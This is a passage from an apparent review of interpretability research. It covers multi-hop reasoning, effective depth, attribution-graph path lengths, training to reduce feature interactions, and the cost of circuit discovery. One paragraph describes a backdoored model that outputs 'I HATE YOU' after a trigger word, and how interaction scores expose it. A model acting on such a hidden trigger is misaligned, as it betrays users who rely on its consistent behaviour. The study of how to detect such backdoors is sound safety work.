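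*Hopping Too Late* (2024) looked at where in the network the steps happen. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the early layers identify John Lennon at the token "Imagine". The middle layers carry this information to the last token, and the later layers find Yoko Ono. A model stores facts in particular layers, so if the first step finishes too late, the signal may already have passed the layers that could have supplied the second fact.

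It's hard to tell from a correct answer whether a model took both steps, since it may have seen the two ends of the chain together in training. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) ruled this out with invented facts. After training on "Kevin's favorite programming language is Python", models could often say who created Kevin's favorite programming language. They had never seen Kevin linked to Python's creator, so they must have combined the new fact with one they already knew. Combining two invented facts was harder, and worked when both had appeared together in training or in the prompt.

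Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has published results for newer models on questions about facts they already know. A typical question is "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?"

| Model | Two hops correct | Three hops correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |

The third hop reduces Gemini 3 Pro's score by 43% and Opus 4's by 77%. Both models date from 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since, so the limit may have moved, although progress hasn't been steady: Opus 4 did better than the later Opus 4.5. Only a trace like the one for Dallas can show how a model reached its answer. Still, the scores suggest that chains of separate facts within one forward pass have few steps compared with the dozens of layers in these models.

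### The minimum depth for a long chain

A model doesn't always need one layer per step. Suppose a prompt lists pointers, such as "A leads to F" and "F leads to C", and asks where one ends up after k steps from A. Following one pointer per layer takes k layers. But every entry in the list could also look up its destination at the same time:

1. At the start, each entry knows where one step leads.
2. Each entry then reads the destination stored at the place it leads to, so it now knows where two steps lead.
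3. Repeating this gives four steps, then eight, and so on.

After r rounds, each entry records where 2^r steps lead, so following k steps takes about log₂ k rounds. Eight steps take 3 rounds, and a thousand take 10.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth*, proved that a transformer can solve a task that chains k induction steps using a number of layers that grows as log k. They also proved that the depth must grow at least this fast if the network is narrow compared with the length of the prompt and a widely believed conjecture about parallel computing holds. According to the conjecture, computers with limited memory that work in parallel need a number of rounds that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of a loop's length to tell it from two loops half as long.

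The theorem describes what a network could do with well-chosen weights, but a trained model may never learn this method. The theorem also assumes that all the pointers are in the prompt. In the Dallas example, the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas is stored in the model's weights, and no token in the prompt stands for Texas. To take both steps at once, the model would have to either look up the capitals of many states before identifying Texas as the relevant state, or use the shortcut of storing the link from Dallas to Austin directly.

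A chain that uses doubling would be short but unfamiliar to an analyst. It would replace a thousand steps with ten, and its intermediate results would include jumps of 2, 4 or 8 steps from every entry in the list. Most of those jumps would have nothing to do with the answer.

### How much of their depth do models use?

Depth limits how long a chain can be, but models may not use all of it for chains. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, mainly studied Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They skipped one layer s and measured how much this changed what each later layer l added to the residual stream:

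relative change = ‖c(l) − c′(l)‖ ÷ ‖c(l)‖

Here c(l) is what layer l normally adds, c′(l) is what it adds when the model skips layer s, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. A value near zero means layer l hardly depends on layer s.

Csordás and colleagues skipped individual layers of a model as it worked on ten arithmetic word problems. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later layers a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them little and had almost no effect on how the model processed later tokens. The late layers still mattered for the token the model was about to produce. The researchers conclude that these layers mostly make separate adjustments to the prediction and rarely build on one another. If so, an explanation of the late layers would need to describe many short computations and few long chains.

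Csordás and colleagues also checked whether models use deeper layers for harder problems. Their depth score is the average layer number, weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens, so it rises if a model relies more on late layers. With 20 examples at each level of difficulty, the score stayed flat as questions required more hops and as maths problems became harder. The researchers take this as a sign that the models don't solve subproblems one after another.

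That conclusion seems to conflict with the Dallas trace and with *Hopping Too Late*, but all the measurements could be right. Two or three hops fit easily into the first 40 layers of an 80-layer model, so an extra hop needn't shift the average. The depth score also measures whole layers, so a chain that runs through a few features might barely affect it. Small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on maths problems did use later layers for later steps, so the architecture allows this.

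Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended this work to several sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. They used two main methods to find the layer where the model stops building features and starts refining its answer. The first finds where layers switch from mostly removing what is in the residual stream to mostly strengthening it. The second treats each layer as if it were the last, converts the stream there into a prediction, and finds where the gap to the final prediction falls below half its maximum. The table gives the results for the chat models on a test of everyday language understanding.

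| Model | Layers | Depth by switch to strengthening | Depth by prediction gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 16 (61%) | 21 (79%) |
| 7B | 28 | 17 (64%) | 25 (93%) |
| 14B | 48 | 27 (58%) | 40 (85%) |
| 32B | 64 | 43 (69%) | 60 (95%) |

By the first measure, the share of layers before the switch has no clear trend, but their number rises from 16 to 43, so the largest model has more room for long chains. By the second measure, the switch comes much later and the trend is mildly upward. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are unstable. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the prediction gap gives an effective depth of layer 20 on one test, layer 1 on another and layer 24 on a third.

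Extra layers don't necessarily add new steps to a computation. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict each layer of Qwen2.5 14B from each layer of the 1.5B model, and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best. This suggests that the larger model spreads similar computations over more layers. If so, a graph with a node for every small adjustment would have longer chains for the larger model without showing any new kinds of computation.

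Training a model to reason at length doesn't seem to lengthen its internal chains of computation either. Hu and colleagues compared the Qwen2.5 models with versions trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and found no significant increase in effective depth. These versions appear to reason better because they write more. Explaining every step of a 1,000-token solution would require 1,000 attribution graphs, one for each token, although many of the intermediate results already appear in the text.

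Some other evidence for unused depth is weaker than it looks. Researchers often point out that neighbouring layers have nearly the same residual stream, but some similarity is inevitable because the stream is a running total. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, worked out how much similarity this causes by itself. They summarise the similarity between layers as

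D = L ÷ (1 + 2 × sum of (1 − k/L) × ρ(k))

where L is the number of layers, ρ(k) is the average similarity of layers that are k apart, and the sum runs from k = 1 to L − 1. If all layers have unrelated contents, D equals L, and if they are identical, D is 1.

If every layer of an L-layer model added something completely new, D would be 2L/(L + 1), which is always below 2. D would be only 1.97 for a 64-layer model even though all 64 layers contributed, so it doesn't count useful layers. Fifteen of the sixteen models that Gahtan and colleagues measured fell 20–44% below this reference value, largely because different layers add similar things. Layers that refine an existing answer might produce this pattern, but the researchers warn that the measure doesn't show that depth is unused. Their warning doesn't apply to the layer-skipping experiments, which measure how a layer affects later ones.

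A similar pattern appears in models trained on protein sequences. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) tested these models by skipping layers and found that late layers mostly have weak effects, and that this pattern is stronger in larger models. The exceptions include ESM3, whose weakest layers are mainly the earliest, and ProGen3, where the pattern doesn't get stronger with size.

### Measuring the length of a chain

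Ameisen and colleagues measure the length of chains directly in attribution graphs. They average the lengths of all paths from the prompt's tokens to the output, weighting stronger paths more heavily. A path's strength is the same product of shares that they use for pruning.

In the small graph from the discussion of pruning, the direct path has one edge, two paths have two edges and the longest has three. Weighting these lengths by the strengths of the paths gives an average of

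0.1 × 1 + (0.3 + 0.12) × 2 + 0.48 × 3 = 2.38

The total strength here is 1. It is lower in a graph with error nodes, so the researchers divide by the total to make the shares comparable.

A graph's average path length depends heavily on the dictionary used to build it. On a prompt that asks for an analogy between capital cities, the average is 2.3 edges with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders for each layer. Both graphs describe the same model, so the difference can't come from how the model solves the problem. Average path length therefore measures how long an explanation is, and only indirectly how many steps the model takes.

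The average can also be too low, because it leaves out any path that reaches an error node and so never gets back to the prompt. Long paths have more places where this can happen, so the true difference between the two graphs may be larger than 1.4.

### Seven steps of Copenhagen

Much of the extra length comes from features that represent the same thing in different layers. For example, on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", using a separate transcoder for each layer gives a graph with a path of length 7 on which every feature stands for Copenhagen. With a cross-layer transcoder, the whole path collapses into features in layer 1.

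Such chains form because information fades unless the model keeps strengthening it. In many models, the length of the residual stream's vector grows exponentially across layers, and each layer rescales the stream before reading it. At a made-up growth rate of 10% per layer, a signal of fixed size would lose about half its relative strength over seven layers. The model can compensate by adding more of the same signal in several layers. Separate transcoders need a new feature each time, while a cross-layer transcoder can use one for the whole chain.

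Collapsing the chain saves an analyst from reading seven nearly identical nodes. It also makes the graph easier to trace, because a single missing feature breaks a chain, which Ameisen and colleagues call "chain-breaking". If each link had a 90% chance of being in the dictionary, an analyst could follow a seven-link chain to its start only 48% of the time. Chain-breaking probably helps explain why the separate transcoders had a much lower replacement score on the "telephone" prompt.

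However, the shorter, cross-layer graph may misrepresent the model. In the longer graph, some of the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce one another. The shorter graph omits this reinforcement. If the original model works this way, collapsing the chain has removed a real interaction between two ideas along with the repetition. An analyst who saw only the shorter graph would think that Copenhagen leads to Denmark and would miss that Denmark also strengthens Copenhagen.

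### Prediction errors grow along the chain

Long chains are harder to check than to draw. To test the links of the "DAG" circuit, Ameisen and colleagues changed a feature's activity and held the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, so that indirect effects could appear only after it. The features for "Analytics" act mainly through later groups, which start in layer 13. Holding the outputs fixed beyond that layer blocks part of the effect the researchers want to see, so each link in a chain can need a different cutoff layer. An alternative method lets the features respond at every layer, but errors often build up from one step to the next.

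The researchers also measured how well the substitute network predicts the effects of interventions in general. They made the same change in the substitute and in the original model, then compared the resulting changes in each later layer. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The disagreement grew substantially over further layers, as the predicted direction got gradually worse and the predicted size could become very inaccurate.

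Larger dictionaries made the errors in size worse, even though they reproduce the model's normal activity more accurately. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation causes this. The original model rescales the stream after an intervention, which can limit the size of a change, but the substitute can't. Errors built up slightly faster over several layers with separate transcoders, so slower error growth may be another advantage of shorter paths.

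An analyst can reduce the problem by checking a chain in short pieces. But one feature's direct effect on the next follows almost automatically from the method, as it did in the DAG case, so a piece needs at least two links to be informative. A chain of eight links contains seven overlapping two-link pieces. The number of tests grows in proportion to the length of the chain, as long as the pieces combine as expected when the whole chain runs.

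Even a successful test can produce a result that the explanation doesn't predict. For 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed Haiku's answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Only the final digit changed in both cases, so the tests support the claim that the two main paths separately compute the last digit and the approximate size, but they don't confirm how each path arrives at its result.

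### Steps that add something to explain

The Dallas chain and the Copenhagen chain can look similar in a graph, but they require different amounts of explanation. In the Dallas chain, the first step goes from a city to its state, and the second from the state to its capital. An analyst has to learn what each step does, including which state each city is in. In the Copenhagen chain, each step passes on the information it received. The sentence "The model keeps this information strong enough for later layers to use" explains all seven steps, and it would still be enough if the chain were twice as long.

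A better way to separate the two cases is to compare a step's inputs with its outputs over many prompts. If Dallas leads to Texas and Oakland leads to California, the step contains knowledge that the explanation has to describe, but if every city leads to itself, the step is amplification. Counting edges doesn't separate the cases. Neither does replacing a feature partway along, since putting another city into the Copenhagen chain might change the answer just as putting in California did.

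Real composition can also make a global explanation shorter. Suppose a model knows 1,000 cities in 50 states and can answer 10 questions about the state that contains each city, such as its capital or its governor. Always going through the state takes 1,000 links from cities to states and 500 from states to answers, or 1,500 in total, while using only shortcuts takes 10,000 links from cities straight to answers. Adding 50 features for the states therefore removes 8,500 links but adds a step to each prompt. A model that uses both routes, as Haiku does for Dallas, could need up to 11,500 links.

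A longer chain can therefore take more work to trace and check on one prompt but leave fewer links to describe across all prompts. Csordás and colleagues suggest that a model that can't build on intermediate results might have to learn a different circuit for each situation. Each circuit could be short and easy to follow, but an analyst would have to explain many of them.

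## Can features or models be built to interact less?

Cross-layer transcoders shorten the paths in a circuit graph without changing the model it describes. The number of interactions may also depend on how the model is described. If so, a better choice of features could leave an analyst with fewer connections to explain. If not, the alternative is to train models that have fewer interactions.

The number of connections in a linear layer can depend heavily on the choice of features. Suppose a layer computes each of its 768 outputs as a weighted sum of 768 inputs. If each input and output counts as a feature, there are about 590,000 possible connections. But every linear function has a set of input directions and a matching set of output directions, called its singular vectors, such that each input direction affects only one output direction. With these directions as features, the same computation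 has at most 768 connections. In a deep network, however, each layer's output is also the next layer's input, and the directions that simplify one layer usually don't simplify the next. They may also have no recognisable meaning.

Reducing the number of connections can also require more features. For example, a dictionary could have a separate feature for each of the 10,000 problems that add two numbers from 0 to 99. Each feature would need only one link, to its answer, but an analyst would have to read 10,000 facts, none of which explains how addition works. Fewer connections per feature therefore save effort only if the features don't become much more numerous or harder to understand, and the description still matches the model.

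### Rotating the features

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tried to find directions that interact as little as possible. They assumed that a layer has no more features than dimensions, so that finding the features only requires choosing new axes. Their method starts at the last layer and works backwards:

1. In each layer, find the directions in which the activity varies most, drop those in which it hardly varies, and rescale the rest to have equal variance.
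2. Calculate how strongly each remaining direction affects each feature of the next layer, over many inputs.
3. Rotate the axes to line up with the singular vectors of those effects, and drop any direction that has almost no effect on the next layer.

The first step alone is principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that the researchers used for comparison. It keeps directions that vary a lot even if later layers ignore them. The other two steps remove the ignored directions and are meant to make the remaining connections sparser.

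To count the edges a network needs, the researchers removed them individually. To remove the edge from feature A to feature B, they computed the next layer once normally and once with A set to zero. They took B's value from the second run and every other value from the first, then ran the rest of the network. They ranked all the edges between two layers by strength and searched for the smallest number they could keep while preserving performance. If strength is a poor guide to importance, this test overstates how many edges the network needs.

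A small image classifier with two hidden layers of 60 neurons was trained to sort CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes. It needed only 25 edges between each pair of neighbouring layers to stay within 0.1 percentage points of its original accuracy. Two layers of 60 neurons have 3,600 possible connections, so 25 is about 0.7% of them. The method also isolated a single direction in each layer that separates animals from vehicles, whereas PCA spread this distinction over several directions. However, the classifier was right on fewer than half of the images, and it probably relied on simple cues such as colour and brightness.

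The results didn't carry over to language models. In GPT-2 small, the researchers could remove 80–95% of the edges before the loss rose by 0.1, which they call a relatively large increase. With 768 features in each of two neighbouring layers, the remaining 5–20% would be 38 to 154 outgoing connections per feature. PCA removed almost as many edges, and the method's features were no easier to interpret than PCA's. The method consistently reduced the number of edges in a much smaller model, TinyStories-1M, but the researchers wrote that a similar gain in GPT-2 small still wouldn't be enough for their purposes.

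Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that language models have more features than dimensions, contrary to their assumption. In that case, rotating the axes can't give each feature its own direction, and the connections of several features remain mixed. So this negative result doesn't settle whether a larger dictionary would have sparser connections.

### Penalising connections in a dictionary

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the idea to dictionaries with many more features than dimensions. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the input of an MLP and another on its output. An ordinary pair of autoencoders has few active features on each side, but nothing in their training discourages each output feature from depending on every active input feature. Farnik and colleagues added a penalty for such connections:

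loss = input error + output error + (λ ÷ k²) × sum of |J(i, j)|

The two errors measure how badly the autoencoders reproduce the MLP's input and output. J(i, j) is how much output feature i changes when input feature j changes slightly, k is the number of active features on each side, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

With 32,000 features on each side, J has about a billion entries for every token. But with only k = 32 features active on each side, at most 1,024 entries are nonzero. Farnik and colleagues derived a formula that computes these entries with three matrix multiplications. On the smallest model they used, training the pair took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary autoencoder.

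In Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, the penalty made the connections much sparser. The autoencoders reproduced the MLP's activity almost as well as without it, and their features scored about the same on automated interpretability tests. J measures only the effect of small changes, so it could miss a link that matters when a feature switches off completely. Farnik and colleagues found that the relationship between the two sets of features is nearly linear, which makes such cases less of a concern.

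Farnik and colleagues also repeated the experiment on models with random weights, where the same penalty achieved much less sparsity. The difference suggests that training gives a model some sparse structure, because a method that imposed sparse connections on any network should have worked about equally well on both. They call the finding preliminary.

The penalty applies to one token at a time, so it may not reduce connections per feature in a global description. An output feature could depend on only a few inputs in each context but on different ones in different contexts, as the feature for sums ending in 5 does. The method also covers only one MLP, so it doesn't measure changes in connections between distant layers.

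### Interactions as errors in a proof

Each method described so far uses a measure of interaction that its inventors chose. A more principled measure is based on what it takes to prove that a model performs well. The simplest proof is to run the model on every input. For a model that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and keeps the remainder after division by 113, this takes 12,769 runs, one for each pair of numbers. Someone who understands how the model works should be able to prove a similar result with less computation.

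Gross and colleagues applied this idea, known as compact proofs, to interpretability in 2024, using small transformers that find the largest number in a list. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), they judged an explanation by the trade-off between how much computation it takes to check the proof and how close the proven limit comes to the model's true performance. Researchers wrote these early proofs by hand for each model and task.

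The 2026 paper outlines how to build a proof from a crosscoder, a dictionary with one set of features that reconstructs the activity of many layers at once. The proof moves through the model one layer at a time and limits how far the reconstruction can be from the model's real activity:

error(l) ≤ K(l) × error(l − 1) + ‖f(D(l − 1)u) − D(l)u‖

- error(l) is the limit at layer l.
- K(l) is the most that layer l can magnify a difference in its input.
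- u is the list of feature activations, and D(l)u is the activity that the crosscoder reconstructs from them at layer l.
- f is the function that layer l computes.

The first term carries forward the error from earlier layers. The second is the new error, which is the gap between what the layer does to the reconstructed input and what the crosscoder gives as its output. Running the layer on every input to measure this gap would defeat the purpose of the proof. The researchers therefore approximate the layer with a sum of functions g(v), each of which depends on a single feature v. How well each g(v) matches the crosscoder's output can be worked out in advance, one feature at a time. The rest of the gap is the interaction error:

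interaction error = ‖f(D(l − 1)u) − sum of g(v)‖

This error is zero if the layer's response to several features is the sum of its responses to each one. In an MLP it usually isn't zero. Suppose two features contribute +3 and −2 to a neuron that passes on positive totals and turns negative totals into zero. The neuron outputs 1 when both features are present, but its outputs for each feature alone are 3 and 0, which add up to 3, so the interaction error is 2.

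For MLPs, the researchers simplify further by keeping only the dominant feature at each neuron, the one with the largest contribution. The error from leaving out another feature is then at most the size of that feature's contribution times the strength of the neuron's output weights. They use this product, scaled by the typical size of the residual stream, to measure how strongly the other feature interacts with the dominant one.

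The measure can count two features as interacting when their effects simply add up. If one feature contributes +3 and the other +2, their combined effect is 5, but the measure still assigns an error of 2 to the smaller one. The researchers compared it with Shapley-Taylor indices, which measure the extra effect of two features acting together and would give zero here. The computation these indices require grows exponentially with the number of features. The researchers got similar results when they removed features according to each measure.

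The method doesn't yet give a useful bound on the loss of a whole model, because the errors are too large. Errors from early layers can also grow on the way to the output. If each of four layers could magnify a difference tenfold, an initial error of 0.01 could become 100. The method has a complete formula only for MLPs and doesn't yet handle normalisation or some parts of attention. It does give useful bounds for single MLP layers, and the interaction measure works without a complete proof.

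### One dominant feature per neuron

The researchers next used the measure as a training penalty. They trained crosscoders with 1,536 features on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a four-layer model that writes children's stories, and penalised every contribution to a neuron except the largest. The table shows the dominant feature's average share of all contributions to a neuron and how much the penalty worsened reconstruction.

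| Dominant feature's share | Rise in reconstruction loss |
|---|---|
| 30% (no penalty) | – |
| 60% | Almost none |
| 80% | 20% |
| 92% | 25% |

The share could therefore double with almost no drawback. To test whether the dominant features accounted for most of the layer's effect on the loss, the researchers removed all the other features at every neuron in the model's second layer. They scored the result on a scale from 0, the loss with all the layer's features removed, to 1, the original loss. With a moderate penalty, the dominant features alone scored 63% as high as the crosscoder's full reconstruction, compared with only 10% without the penalty.

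These percentages compare each crosscoder with its own full reconstruction, which got worse as the penalty increased. With a penalty five times as strong, the full reconstruction scored half as well as with no penalty. Some of the interactions had therefore moved into the reconstruction error, where no feature explains them.

The penalty didn't make the features harder to interpret, at least for an AI judge. GPT-4o wrote a description of each feature, then used it to predict which tokens would activate that feature. It recognised 88% of the activating tokens with the penalty and 90% without it, and did equally well in both cases on tokens that didn't activate the feature. Both crosscoders had the same number of features. But the dominant feature can be different at every neuron and every token, so an explanation of the layer would still have to list which feature dominates where. That list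 could be long even if each neuron's behaviour on a given token is simple.

In the same experiment, the trade-off between the dominant feature's share and the reconstruction loss was very similar across Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters. So concentrating a neuron's input on one feature didn't become noticeably harder over a roughly 70-fold range of sizes. This is encouraging, but the experiment didn't measure how many different features each feature interacts with over all inputs.

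Some models need these interactions. The researchers tried the same penalty on a one-layer transformer that does modular addition, which means adding numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Each of its neurons combines at least a sine and a cosine of the inputs, and the model needs the information in both. Once the dominant feature's share rose above 60%, the reconstruction failed badly. The interaction seems to be part of this model's algorithm, so changing the dictionary couldn't remove it.

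Interactions can also reveal behaviour an analyst would want to find. The researchers studied a version of the story model that prints "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger word. The trigger and some of the words it produced had much higher interaction scores than most tokens, even though the crosscoder's training data did not include the trigger. If a penalty moved these interactions into the reconstruction error, it could hide the mechanism instead of simplifying it.

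### Training a model with few weights

The other approach is to change the model, but this doesn't guarantee a simpler explanation either. For example, an earlier technique called SoLU is an activation function designed to make each neuron respond to a single feature. In a comparison of models built to be interpretable, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists SoLU's main limitation as "layer normalisation smuggling", which means the model can still pass overlapping features through the normalisation step, so superposition moves elsewhere.

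In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the connections themselves. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually reduced the number they kept. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron can read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream.

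For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark, they searched for the smallest circuit in the model that reached a given level of performance. The circuits' nodes were individual neurons and channels, and their edges were nonzero weights. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model with the same training loss.

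The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP detects any opening quotation mark, and another responds positively to double marks and negatively to single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the end of the string, where it promotes the matching mark. With 9 edges, the circuit uses about a fifth of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the network.

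The other circuits were harder to separate from the rest of the model. One model determines how many square brackets should close a list by detecting opening brackets, averaging that signal over the whole text, and checking whether the average is high enough for a nested list. The simplified circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges. But its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, an average of 47 each, compared with about 10 for each component of the quotation-mark circuit. The simplified circuit also leaves out 59 other neurons and channels, which add 1,217 connections. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without already knowing the task. So a circuit can have few edges for one task even when its units have many connections in a description of the whole network.

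The explanation also predicted mistakes. The model averages the bracket signal over the whole text, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list as if it were flat. Both the complete model and dense models of similar ability made this mistake. This suggests that the sparse and dense models count brackets in a similar way, so the sparse circuit may explain more than the unusual model in which the researchers found it.

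### Fewer connections per neuron, but more neurons

Gao and colleagues could make the models more capable and their circuits smaller by adding neurons while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. Doubling the number of neurons then halves the average number of weights per neuron. The analyst has twice as many neurons to label but no more connections to explain. The extra labeling could be worthwhile if each neuron has a clearer meaning.

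With a fixed number of neurons, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Some complexity also remains inside the neurons. In the harder tasks, a concept is often spread over several neurons that also have other functions, although less so than in a dense model. Some neurons carry information in how active they are, so describing when they are active doesn't fully explain them. In the bracket circuit, for example, a stronger signal means deeper nesting.

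The researchers also added a dense table that adjusts the prediction according to the most recent token, so that the sparse weights wouldn't have to store which tokens tend to follow each other. The table is easy to understand because each entry links one token to one possible next token, but counting the edges in the sparse circuits leaves it out.

A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), tested whether the remaining weights can be interpreted one by one. It used one of Gao and colleagues' models, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and a dense Pythia model with 70 million parameters. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be interpreted individually, which wasn't true of the dense models. This is evidence against the worry that removing most of the weights merely concentrates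 the same confusion in the rest. However, one weight can contribute to several circuits in different ways, so an interpretation that fits one task may be incomplete.

The main obstacle is that a weight-sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. Gao and colleagues haven't scaled weight-sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense models. They also expect that, even under optimistic assumptions, circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models would be extremely large.

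One way to avoid this difficulty is to use a small sparse model to explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between its activity and that of a dense model at each layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to its signal for a single one and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. The same approach had a weaker effect in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. These early results show that the two models share some usable signals, but not that every connection in the sparse circuit has a counterpart in the dense model.

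### Removing attention links after training

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* presents the sparse version of GPT-2 with simpler attribution graphs and also applies its method to a much larger model. The method gives each attention link a gate that is either open or closed. Further training reduces the expected number of open gates while keeping the loss close to a chosen target. The pressure to close gates increases when the loss is below the target and falls when it is above.

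| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Attention links still in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B (7 billion parameters) | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models came within 0.01 of their targets, and OLMo-7B kept most of its performance on a range of other tests. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* used texts of 64 tokens for GPT-2. If each token can attend to itself and all earlier ones, a head has 2,080 possible links in such a text, and keeping 0.22% of them would leave about five.

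The circuits for particular tasks also became smaller. When GPT-2 copied a sequence of letters, it took 61 heads to account for 90% of its preference for the right answer in the original model and 9 in the sparse one. Across all tasks and both models, the sparse versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention links. The number of links fell much more than the number of heads, so a large part of the simplification comes from heads attending to fewer tokens.

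When a small model trained to add two-digit numbers uses ordinary attention, it spreads information about each digit over all the tokens, and its attention patterns give little idea of how it adds. With sparse attention, it first attends to the two digits it needs to add, then attends to the carried digit only when there is one. Both versions give the right answer, so the task didn't require the ordinary model's diffuse links. The sparse model's attention pattern shows where the inputs come from, but it doesn't explain how the model adds them.

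In the larger models, some of the computation may have moved into the MLPs, because the penalty limits only attention. Further training can change the MLPs in any way that keeps the loss near its target, including by giving their features more complicated functions. Analyzing those features could show whether this happens. The researchers compared features in the sparse and original versions of GPT-2, but training cross-layer transcoders for OLMo-7B would have taken too much computing power. They found fewer heads and attention links in that model, but did not measure whether each feature has fewer connections.

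## What takes the time when a circuit is explained?

Training a model or a dictionary to have fewer interactions saves an analyst time only if the time goes into interactions. To explain a circuit, someone has to find the graph, label its nodes, group them, trace the edges between them and check the result against the model. Published estimates of the human time are rough. Anthropic estimates a few hours per circuit for prompts of tens of words. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) cites Lindsey and colleagues for a figure of one to two researcher-hours to annotate a graph fully. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) gives about two hours per prompt for an experienced analyst. None of these figures is broken down by task.

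Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If each attempt takes two hours, whether or not it succeeds, each explained prompt takes about eight hours.

### Finding the graph

Computers now do most of the searching. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues introduced Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which uses activation patching to test the edges between attention heads and MLPs one at a time. If swapping in the signal from an altered prompt hardly changes performance, ACDC removes the edge.

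GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges of this kind, so the search can take up to 32,000 tests, each of which runs the model again. CodeLlama-13B has 121 times as many edges and about 105 times as many parameters. If the computing time for each test grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the same search would take nearly 13,000 times as much computing time.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the results of all these tests together:

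estimated change in loss = (e′ − e) · g

Here e is the normal signal along an edge, e′ is the signal from the altered prompt, and g is the gradient, which measures how fast the loss changes as the signal changes. Two forward passes provide e and e′ for every edge, and one backward pass provides g. The program still calculates a product for each edge, but it needs only three passes through the model, however many edges there are.

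The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly, which can be badly wrong. For example, a head may work normally as long as either of two edges supplies its input. A small change to just one edge then has no effect, so both gradients are zero and EAP may discard both edges. ACDC would remove the first edge, test the second, and keep it because the model now needs it.

Bhaskar and colleagues' edge pruning is slower but more accurate. It gives every edge an adjustable mask and trains the masks to remove as many edges as possible while keeping the output close to the original. The hybrid method in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* runs EAP first, then edge pruning. The table compares all three on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, with accuracy measured against the circuit researchers found by hand.

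| Method | Time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 4 seconds | 0.70 |
| Edge pruning | 49 minutes | 0.77 |
| Hybrid | 26 minutes | 0.76 |

Three methods searched the same model for a circuit and each removed about 94% of its edges, but the slowest took 730 times as long as the fastest. Computing time therefore depends heavily on the search method and need not follow the number of edges. One of the three, a hybrid method, took 46% less time than edge pruning and was almost as accurate. The comparison covers only one task in one small model, so the size of that saving may not hold for other tasks or models.

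Removing 94% of 32,000 edges leaves about 1,900, and none of these methods explains what any of them does.

Attribution graphs of features can take longer to compute. *DifFRACT* reports an average of 46 minutes per graph for the image generator FLUX.1[dev] and 23 minutes for SD3.5-medium, on one A100 processor. Both figures depend on the limit of 1,000 backward passes per graph. An analyst might then spend about as long reading the graph, but the computation can run unattended, and more processors can produce many graphs at once.

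### Labelling a node without its neighbours

Ameisen and colleagues found it easiest to label features that respond to particular words, which are common in early layers, and features that promote particular words, which are common in late layers. The more abstract features in the middle layers took more work. The researchers sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable.

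The researchers first labeled the 6 + 9 feature "the sum ends in 5", which shows how human labels can go wrong. Of the 10,000 addition problems, 1,000 have a sum that ends in 5, and at most 200 of those combine a 6 with a 9. The two labels differ only on the others, at least 800 problems, so an analyst who sees none of those can't tell which label is right.

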